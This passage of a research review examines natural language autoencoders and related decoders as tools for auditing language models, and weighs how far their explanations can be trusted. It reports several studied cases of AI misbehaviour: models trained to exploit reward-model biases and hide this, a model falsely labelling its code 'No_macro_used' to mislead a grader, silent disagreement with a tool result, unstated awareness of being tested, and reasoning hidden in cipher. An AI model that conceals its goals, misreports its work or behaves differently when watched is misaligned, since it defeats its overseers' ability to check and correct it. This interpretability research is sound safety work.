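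It is less clear whether codes of this kind occur in the NLAs researchers use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased their explanations, shuffled the points and translated the text into French. These changes lowered the FVE only slightly, and the effect did not grow during training. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) had an uninvolved model rewrite explanations from one released NLA. The rewriting worsened the result by only 2.1% of the distance to an explanation of a different state.

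Paraphrasing and translation are good tests for codes hidden in phrasing or word order. They are weaker tests for the codes in Dingeto's stories because they keep the false content. For example, "mirror" becomes *miroir* in French, and a reconstructor that treats mirrors as a sign of compasses could still recover the compass. An independent reconstructor would be a better test, but Dingeto reports that test only for the synthetic stories.

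The audit of the Qwen NLA provides some evidence that few false claims work as codes. A false claim has to be grounded to work as a code, and only about 2% of the specific claims were detectably grounded. But the flip test has low sensitivity, so it could miss codes for the same reason that it misses grounded true claims.

### RECAP: training the model to be readable

An alternative is to change the model whose hidden states the NLA explains. Dingeto first tried training that model to bring its states closer to their reconstructions. The training removed from the states whatever the reconstructor had failed to recover. Even freshly trained probes could no longer find that content, although the model predicted text as well as before. The explanations would then be more complete only because the states contained less to explain.

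RECAP, short for "Readable Encodings via Co-trained Auxiliary Predictors", instead trains the target model to keep chosen facts in a readable form. Dingeto attaches small linear predictors, called heads, to one layer. In the stories, the heads have to predict the slot values from the hidden state. The model trains on the sum of its usual loss and theirs:

total loss = language-modeling loss + *w* × head loss

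The weight *w* sets how much readability counts. The correct answers for the heads come from the text, so the model can't lower their loss by discarding the information. The heads also read the vector directly, so there is no intermediate explanation in which a code could develop. After training, Dingeto discards the heads' own scores and checks the result with new probes.

In the stories, new probes recovered the chosen facts perfectly, but the language-modeling loss rose by 0.001 nats (the unit for a loss computed with natural logarithms). New NLAs for these models described the chosen facts with nearly perfect accuracy, the reconstruction depended on those facts, and no codes appeared in any of the five runs. For Mia's story, the explanation now correctly named the forest and the compass, and flipping either lowered the score by more than 0.3.

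The verbalizer still made up details it had no information about, such as the acorn at the end of Mia's story. In one run with 400 stories, RECAP eliminated all 733 false claims about the first three slots, but 706 of the 800 claims about the last two were false, compared with 698 without it. The reconstruction no longer depended on the invented endings, so a flip test could identify them as ungrounded.

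The method transferred only partly to Pythia-160M, an open language model with 160 million parameters, already trained on ordinary text. Dingeto continued its training with heads that predicted facts about 64 common content words, such as whether each had appeared in the recent text. This increased the language-modeling loss by about 0.010 nats, which is too small to distinguish from zero. New probes could then detect the words much more reliably.

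A new verbalizer conveyed only some of this information. Across three training runs, 44% to 46% of the words it named had really appeared in the last 64 tokens, compared with at most 6% for models without RECAP. The table gives the detailed results for one run of each, with a drop of 0.02 as the threshold for grounding:

| | Without RECAP | With RECAP |
|---|---|---|
| Named words that were in the text (%) | 6 | 44 |
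| Named words that were grounded (%) | 48 | 78 |

RECAP made the explanations much more accurate, but more words were still grounded than true. At least a third of the words named with RECAP must have been both grounded and false. Dingeto acknowledges that the method narrowed this gap but didn't close it. The codes may therefore have disappeared completely in the stories because the stories have a small vocabulary and a fixed form.

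A probe also read the chosen words more accurately than the verbalizer. When both found the same share of the words present, about 80% of the words the probe reported were correct, compared with 44% to 63% for verbalizers in several versions of the experiment. A larger reconstructor and a direct reward for truth did not close this gap. For content chosen in advance, it seems safer to consult the probe and use the explanation to decide what to check. Probes on the RECAP model still caught most false claims when Dingeto chose the claims to keep the reconstruction score high.

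RECAP helps little with content that nobody thought to include. Probes for the next 64 most common words were no more accurate than probes on a model without RECAP. The method also requires further training of the target model, and most of the benefit disappeared within 250 steps of ordinary fine-tuning without the heads. To preserve the benefit, a developer would have to use the heads throughout later training, or at least every few steps.

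A fact can also be readable from a hidden state without affecting what the model does. When Dingeto altered the hidden state at the layer with the heads, the model's behavior barely changed. RECAP can help show that a state contains the content in an explanation, but not that the model used it.

### Quoting the source text

A verbalizer can also pass the rebuilding test without making a false claim, by copying the text the model has just processed. The reconstructor is built from the same model, so it can use the copied words to compute something close to the original state. The explanation would be accurate, but a reader would learn nothing from it that wasn't already in the transcript.

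Bazzani and Mossing found this in an NLA that received hidden states from 12 consecutive positions and had to rebuild the last one. Its explanations quoted an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the source text, compared with 2.8 for an NLA that received a single state. With 12 states in its input, the verbalizer could recover almost the whole sequence of recent words.

A reconstructor given only the last 12 tokens reached an FVE of 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the full NLA. A verbalizer could therefore get most of the full NLA's score by copying those tokens. This doesn't mean that quotation caused four-fifths of the NLA's success, because its explanations included other material that could convey some of the same information.

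Bazzani and Mossing don't consider this a major problem at present. The NLA with 12 states was better than the baseline at dating books, and most of their other tests showed no clear difference. If quotation had replaced everything useful, its scores should have fallen. But the tests might not detect the loss of information they don't cover.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also saw some verbatim quotation in their NLAs. They point out that a verbalizer can't copy the whole context, because explanations have fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts were longer. But a copy of the last dozen tokens fits easily, and Bazzani and Mossing's result suggests that it may be enough for a fairly good reconstruction.

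To test whether the Qwen NLA's explanations only restate the source text, Dingeto gave its reconstructor that text in place of the explanation. The score fell from 0.84 to 0.27, which Dingeto takes as evidence that the explanation contributes much more than a restatement. But that reconstructor was trained on explanations, not raw text. Bazzani and Mossing trained theirs on the raw tokens and got a much better result. The models and measures differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but Dingeto's control probably underestimates how well a reconstructor could do with the source text alone.

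### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that even a perfect reconstruction would not validate an explanation. Reconstruction requires identifying which state to rebuild, and a description can identify a state without explaining what the state does. They compare this to a police lineup, where a witness may describe a suspect well enough for the police to pick the right person but still be wrong about what that person did.

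Šekrst and Geld's main example is an explanation with two parts. The first is that a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second is that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is enough to locate the state, deleting the second won't change the reconstruction. A false replacement, such as the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, will also pass the test if the new wording doesn't move the rebuilt vector. They call the first part identifying and the second characterizing. An investigator usually wants to know whether the characterizing part is true.

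An intervention can test that part directly. In earlier research they cite, Claude Haiku 3.5 was asked to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers proposed that the model first identified Texas and then used it to find Austin. When they suppressed the internal feature for Texas and substituted one for California, the model answered Sacramento. If the explanation had been wrong about the role of the Texas feature, this change would probably not have produced the predicted answer.

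Denamganaï tested a simpler version of the argument with a released NLA. The reconstructor turned several candidate explanations into vectors, and the explanation whose vector was closest to the original hidden state was selected. This method selected the right explanation in all 320 comparisons with explanations of states from other conversations. When the alternatives were copies of the right explanation with one claim changed to something false, it selected the right one only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

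The second result comes from 35 cases and has a standard error of 6.7 points, which puts it only about one and a half standard errors above chance. It can't show that the reconstructor is completely insensitive to single false claims. The explanations that Denamganaï treated as true also came from the verbalizer and may have contained errors. Still, the contrast with the 320 wins is large and is consistent with Dingeto's finding that most single flips make little difference.

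All the altered claims concerned the text of the conversation, so a person with the transcript could check them without an NLA. Denamganaï did not test claims about what the model planned or believed, which can't be verified from a transcript.

The best reply to Šekrst and Geld is that an explanation's content affects the rebuilt vector, which can then change the model's behavior to match. Changing "rabbit" to "mouse" changed the rhyme, and changing "reward" to "penalty" led Opus 4.6 to give more odd numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted single claims from explanations. Removing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one, so the reconstruction score has some connection with truth.

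Identifying a hidden state and characterizing it also overlap more than the example suggests. If a state really contains a plan to end a line with "rabbit", describing the plan may be the best way to identify the state. A verbalizer would earn a higher reward for that description than for a vague statement about poetry, and a reader would also learn something from it about what the model was going to do.

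Šekrst and Geld accept that characterizing words can change the reconstruction, but they answer that the change counts toward the score whether or not the words are true.

In the deletion test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims related to the text mattered more to the reconstruction than unrelated ones. They would expect this if claims closer to the subject help the reconstruction more, with true claims helping most because they are usually the closest. Both patterns were noisy. All the deleted claims were also about the text, so the test provides no direct evidence about claims about the model's reasoning.

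Šekrst and Geld have the better argument about the value of the score. Neither the steering experiments nor the deletion test makes a high FVE good evidence for any particular claim. But the reply does show that explanations can do more than label a state. A researcher can use one to choose a specific change to the model, predict its effect, and test that prediction.

Šekrst and Geld propose using the reconstructor to check claims about what a hidden state does. A researcher would edit that part of an explanation, then compare the vectors rebuilt from the original and edited versions. If the vectors are the same, the reconstruction score doesn't support the claim, and the researcher should mark it as unverified. If they differ, the researcher can add the difference to the hidden state and check whether the model's behavior changes as expected from the edit.

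This would be a useful filter, but a false claim, such as the invented white jacket in the poem's explanation, might pass it. A further check would be to remove from the hidden state the content that the original explanation describes. If the state contains a plan to write "rabbit" and the model relies on it, removing the plan should make the rhyme less likely.

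## What decoded explanations have contributed to audits

An auditor of a language model can already read everything the model received and wrote, so decoded text is worth producing only if it adds something, such as why the model did an odd thing or what it left unsaid. Such claims are also the hardest to check, and in the flip test, few specific claims in one NLA's explanations were grounded at all. The most informative audits are therefore those where researchers had planted the answer or could look for it another way.

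### A model with a hidden motivation

Anthropic tested NLAs on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motivation. The test comes from an earlier paper, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, in which three teams of auditors uncovered the motivation.

The model had trained on made-up documents about a fictional Oxford study of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The study lists 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. To win, an auditor has to go beyond listing the model's odd habits and discover that it represents them as ways to exploit errors in reward models.

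Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it lacked information about the published test. It could prompt the audited model and, depending on the condition, use an NLA, search the training data, or use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which breaks a hidden state into features from a fixed, learned list. They trained the NLA and the SAE on general text that did not include the made-up documents.

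Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the auditor won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one. In a typical win, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed chocolate in the response, and ran the NLA across that response. Some explanations described the chocolate as a known reward-model bias, most often at the token that marks the start of the assistant's turn. The SAE had features for single habits but not for the idea that connects them.

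Anthropic's summary doesn't include the number of runs behind these percentages. With 40 runs per condition, they could represent 5 wins against 1, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. With 200 runs per condition, they could represent 25 wins against 5, which would be strong evidence of a real difference. Two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand, but only to calibrate the automatic grader.

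The researchers also knew from earlier work that the model had a feature for reward-model bias just before its midpoint, so they trained the NLA there. Explanations from NLAs at two-thirds of the model's depth, the position used for the main tests on Claude, mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

The verbalizer started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained knowledge of the fictional study. It might have detected only chocolate in a hidden state and added the rest of the explanation from its own weights. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think NLA training drew out knowledge that the model already had, which fits this possibility. An auditor looking for hidden knowledge may not care which copy it came from, but the source matters for claims about what the model was representing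 when it wrote the recipe. Running the same verbalizer on an ordinary Haiku 3.5's hidden states for the same recipe would help show whether the knowledge came from the hidden states or the verbalizer's weights.

Under the grading rules, decoded text also counts as evidence in itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a clause that gives credit for findings from the model's internals, so a report could win by quoting explanations that describe the model's habits as reward-model biases. That is reasonable when the researchers already know the answer, but in a real audit the quoted explanations would still need confirmation.

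The NLA again raised the auditor's success rate when the auditor could search all the training data. It did not help when the auditor could search only the pretraining documents, because a query such as "reward model" found the fictional study almost immediately. It also did not significantly increase the number of habits the auditor found. It contributed mainly by connecting habits the auditor had already seen to their common cause.

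*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an earlier auditing agent won the same game 13% of the time, and 42% when many agents ran in parallel and pooled their findings. That agent used a different model and different tools, so the similar percentages are weak evidence about the value of an NLA. Pooling might also help auditors with NLAs.

### Russian replies and a rigged calculator

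Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The explanations referred to Russian well before that word, and the model still replied in Russian when researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers examined five such transcripts, each with a reply in a different language. The explanations named that language long before the reply began and almost never named any other foreign language.

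This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect that someone had translated the prompts in the training data into English but left the responses in the original language. They later found examples that matched this description, so the case for a training fault no longer depends on whether the explanations were accurate. Retraining without those examples would show whether they caused the whole problem.

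In another test, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The transcript shows the discrepancy but not where the model got 491. The decoded explanations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then returned to that result.

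The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much individual features contribute to a particular output. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they contributed more to the answer than the tool's result did. The graph therefore supports the claim about an earlier calculation, although the tool's result also had some influence.

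Deception also appeared in the explanations, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues infer that the model registered the discrepancy and had not planned to deceive. The attribution graph shows only where the number came from, so it can't settle whether this inference is right.

A similar gap remains in an example from Claude Mythos Preview. The model was told not to use macros, used one anyway, and added a variable called "No_macro_used" with the value "True". Anyone who reads the script can see that this is false. The NLA's explanation added a motive, describing the variable as a way to mislead a grader. The odd-number experiment on Opus 4.6 makes unstated reasoning about rewards more plausible in general, but it doesn't confirm this motive in Mythos Preview.

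### Unstated awareness of being tested

Developers test how models behave in dangerous situations, but a model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use. In one of Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair. The model did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning didn't mention a test, but one explanation decoded from its hidden states read, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

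To measure how common this is, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues decoded hidden states at 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if a grader found a reference to testing in at least one of its 50 explanations. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 explanations.

By this measure, Opus 4.6 showed awareness of being tested in 16% of transcripts from a test of whether it takes destructive actions while coding, although it never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and less than 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. It also showed awareness in two of 50 internal coding transcripts, but both were conversations about designing evaluations.

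A transcript counts as aware if even one explanation mentions a test, so small rates add up. If each explanation had an independent 0.6% chance of mentioning one, 26% of transcripts would count as aware. The verbalizer doesn't mention testing at that rate everywhere, since the rate in ordinary conversations is low. But benchmark problems also look different from ordinary requests, and the grader counted phrases such as "Consistent with swebench task format". The verbalizer might be responding to the format even if the model had not concluded that it was being tested.

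Nobody can directly observe what the model believed, so the researchers changed conditions that should affect that belief. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests, measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise. This result has the same weakness, because rewriting a prompt also removes the features that make it look like a benchmark.

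They also changed the model's hidden states by adding a vector that represents the difference between a prompt announcing a test and a similar prompt that doesn't. Adding the vector raised measured awareness on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered awareness. The prompts stayed the same, so their format can't explain the change. But the researchers had put the concept of a test into the states the verbalizer read, so the experiment mainly shows that the verbalizer can detect that concept.

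This is fairly good evidence that the explanations track whether the hidden states represent a situation as a test, but much weaker evidence that this awareness changed what the model did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested. On the blackmail test, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model wrote about it. The 50 sampled tokens often included none from the relevant passage, and even explanations of tokens right next to a written suspicion did not mention the suspicion.

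### RealGuard: an explanation on request

RealGuard (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a safety classifier that reasons in latent thoughts. It reads a conversation and decides whether the request is harmful, whether the response is a refusal, and whether the response is harmful. It uses at most six latent thoughts and stops early when the probability of its end-of-reasoning token exceeds 0.7. A separate 1-billion-parameter decoder can explain a decision if someone asks.

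The decoder receives the latent thoughts, the relevant text of the conversation, and a code for one of the three questions. It learns to write shortened versions of the reasoning in the training data. As in Heima, training the decoder doesn't change the latent thoughts.

Liu and colleagues report how well the decoder does without one of its inputs. A language model reads each explanation along with the conversation and tries to recover the correct label. The recovery score is F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100. The language model separately judges whether the explanation is acceptable, meaning that it broadly fits the conversation and gives enough support to be useful.

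| Decoder receives | Label recovery (F1) | Acceptable explanations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and latent thoughts, 3B classifier | 83.87 | 86.45 |
| Conversation and latent thoughts, 8B classifier | 83.86 | 87.73 |
| Latent thoughts only, 3B classifier | 81.42 | 38.13 |
| Latent thoughts only, 8B classifier | 82.07 | 58.95 |
| Conversation only | 82.25 | 83.75 |

The last row reports the kind of control that Heima's published scores lack. The decoder gets no information from the classifier, yet it still writes an acceptable explanation 84% of the time. Adding the latent thoughts raises that rate by 2.7 to 4 percentage points, so most of what makes these explanations acceptable comes from the conversation, which the auditor can already read.

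Human reviewers agreed with the language model's judgments of acceptability for 94.8% of 386 explanations. That supports using it as a judge, but a reader can find an explanation acceptable without knowing whether it describes the classifier's reasoning.

The recovery score compares the recovered label with the dataset's correct label, not with RealGuard's decision, so a correct explanation scores well even when the decision was wrong. As with SELR, the cases RealGuard got wrong would be more informative.

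Liu and colleagues show one mistake in which the explanation supports the wrong decision. A user asks whether "digoxen" is fatal and is told it isn't. Digoxin is a heart medicine that can kill in an overdose, but RealGuard labels the response unharmful. According to the explanation, the response "provides factual information without any negative implications". RealGuard may have treated the false reassurance as fact, or the decoder may have written a standard sentence for an unharmful response. Either way, someone who read only the explanation would miss the error. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that useful explanations are not necessarily faithful and that fluent ones can support wrong decisions.

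The system's speed is a clearer advantage. The 8B version takes 57 milliseconds to classify a conversation and another 245 to explain all three decisions. GuardReasoner, the classifier it was trained from, takes 792 milliseconds at the same size because it always writes out its reasoning first.

### A model that reasons in cipher

With RealGuard, nobody has a record of the reasoning that the decoder should recover. In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) created a model for which such a record exists. They trained a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model to write its chain of thought in ROT-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places away in the alphabet. Converting the letters back gives the true text, which can serve as the reference.

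Researchers asked the model 50 questions, such as which city is the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born. When they projected its hidden states onto the vocabulary, the top token in the middle-to-late layers was often the English word the model was writing in cipher. A small language model then turned these tokens into readable paragraphs, and a larger one rated their similarity to the true text from 0 to 10.

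The method worked best at layer 58, where it scored much higher than at layer 40. Keeping only high-scoring tokens improved the results further. Fang and Marks also scored pairs of transcripts from different questions as a baseline, similar to a mismatched-state control.

Some of the mistakes came from the language model that wrote the paragraphs. For the question about the first American woman in space, the true text says that Sally Ride was born in California, whose capital is Sacramento. The paragraph wrongly says she was born in Sacramento, but correctly gives the year as 1951. The year appears in neither the true text nor the projected tokens, so the language model probably supplied it from its own knowledge.

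A second example is harder to classify. The question was about the US Secretary of State in 2009. The true text names Hillary Clinton, serving under Barack Obama, but the decoded paragraph begins with Condoleezza Rice, serving under George W. Bush. The projected tokens included "Cond" several times, so the hidden states may have contained Rice as a candidate that the model never wrote. The tokens also included "Obama" but not "Bush". A comparison with the true text counts both Rice and Bush as errors, but only Bush is clearly an invention. An auditor should therefore keep the projected tokens alongside the decoded paragraph.

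Anyone who recognizes ROT-13 can read this model's reasoning without looking at its hidden states. The experiment is valuable because researchers can score the results directly, but it's an easy case. Fang and Marks trained the model on translations of its own English reasoning, which may have kept English words in its middle layers. They warn that a code developed during reinforcement learning might not correspond to English so neatly.

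### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its original

An auditor who has an earlier version of a model can look for what changed. Blasi Núñez and colleagues ran the same prompt through an original model and a fine-tuned version, then subtracted one hidden state from the other:

Δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(original)

They gave this difference to an NLA trained on the original model. The fine-tuned models had learned to conceal a secret word, with 20 words for each of four open models. Although the prompts were ordinary requests that didn't mention the word, the method recovered most of the secret words at one or more positions.

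The best positions to decode came before the user's message, in the system prompt and the tokens that mark the parts of a conversation. Hidden states there don't depend on what the user writes. An auditor could therefore find a secret word without designing a special prompt and before the model had written anything, which isn't possible with inputs and outputs alone.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues also checked how often each model's explanations mentioned the other models' secret words. Most words appeared much more often in the explanations of the model they belonged to. However, "book" appeared often for every model, as did "song" to a lesser extent, so finding either word is weak evidence that it is the secret word of the model under investigation.

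The results were weaker for three Qwen models trained to give harmful advice about money, medicine or extreme sports. An agent that used the NLA's explanations to describe what the training had changed received an average grade of 2.67 out of 5. An agent that could send the models five prompts but had no access to their hidden states received 1.80. Two other methods scored higher than the NLA. Activation oracles, which answer questions about hidden states, received 3.18, and the Activation Difference Lens, which combines vocabulary projection with steering and a method similar to SelfIE, received 3.55.

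The NLA's explanations usually began by describing the genre, such as a blog-style article, and mentioned the subject of the harmful advice only in passing. The agent tended to focus on the genre because it appeared in nearly every explanation.

Reusing an NLA avoids training a new one, but it works only if fine-tuning has not changed the model too much. Reuse failed for a Qwen model with extensive additional training on code. Blasi Núñez and colleagues suggest measuring how much the hidden states have changed before relying on an old NLA.

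### When a decoded statement counts as evidence

The weight of a decoded statement depends on how often the decoder produces it when it is true and how often it does so when it is false:

odds after = odds before × P(statement if true) / P(statement if false)

Blasi Núñez and colleagues trained the Qwen NLA further with a reward for naming secret words. It then mentioned the right word in 35.8% of explanations for models it had not trained on. It mentioned most of the wrong words less than 2% of the time, so the right word appeared at least about 18 times as often as most of the wrong ones.

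If an auditor knew that the secret was one of 20 equally likely words, one mention of a word would raise its probability from 5% to about 49%. With 1,000 equally likely words, the probability would rise only from 0.1% to about 2%. A mention is therefore substantial evidence when the list is short, but most real audits are open searches, where it is only a lead. The forum post *NLA verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B* notes this limit in its own test, which used a classifier trained on the list of quirks it had to find.

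These studies provide no comparable ratio for statements about a model's motives. Estimating one would require many cases in which researchers knew whether the motive was present. Until that is done, a statement such as the one about misleading a grader is a lead to investigate, however specific it sounds. The translated prompts and the attribution graph are examples of how researchers can follow up a lead, by finding evidence that would support the conclusion even if nobody had read the explanation.

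A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model has no hidden motivation. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance of one, and uses a method that finds it 15% of the time and never gives a false alarm. Finding nothing lowers the probability only to about 46%. Because of the cost, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also consider it impractical to decode every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so an auditor has to choose which parts to read.
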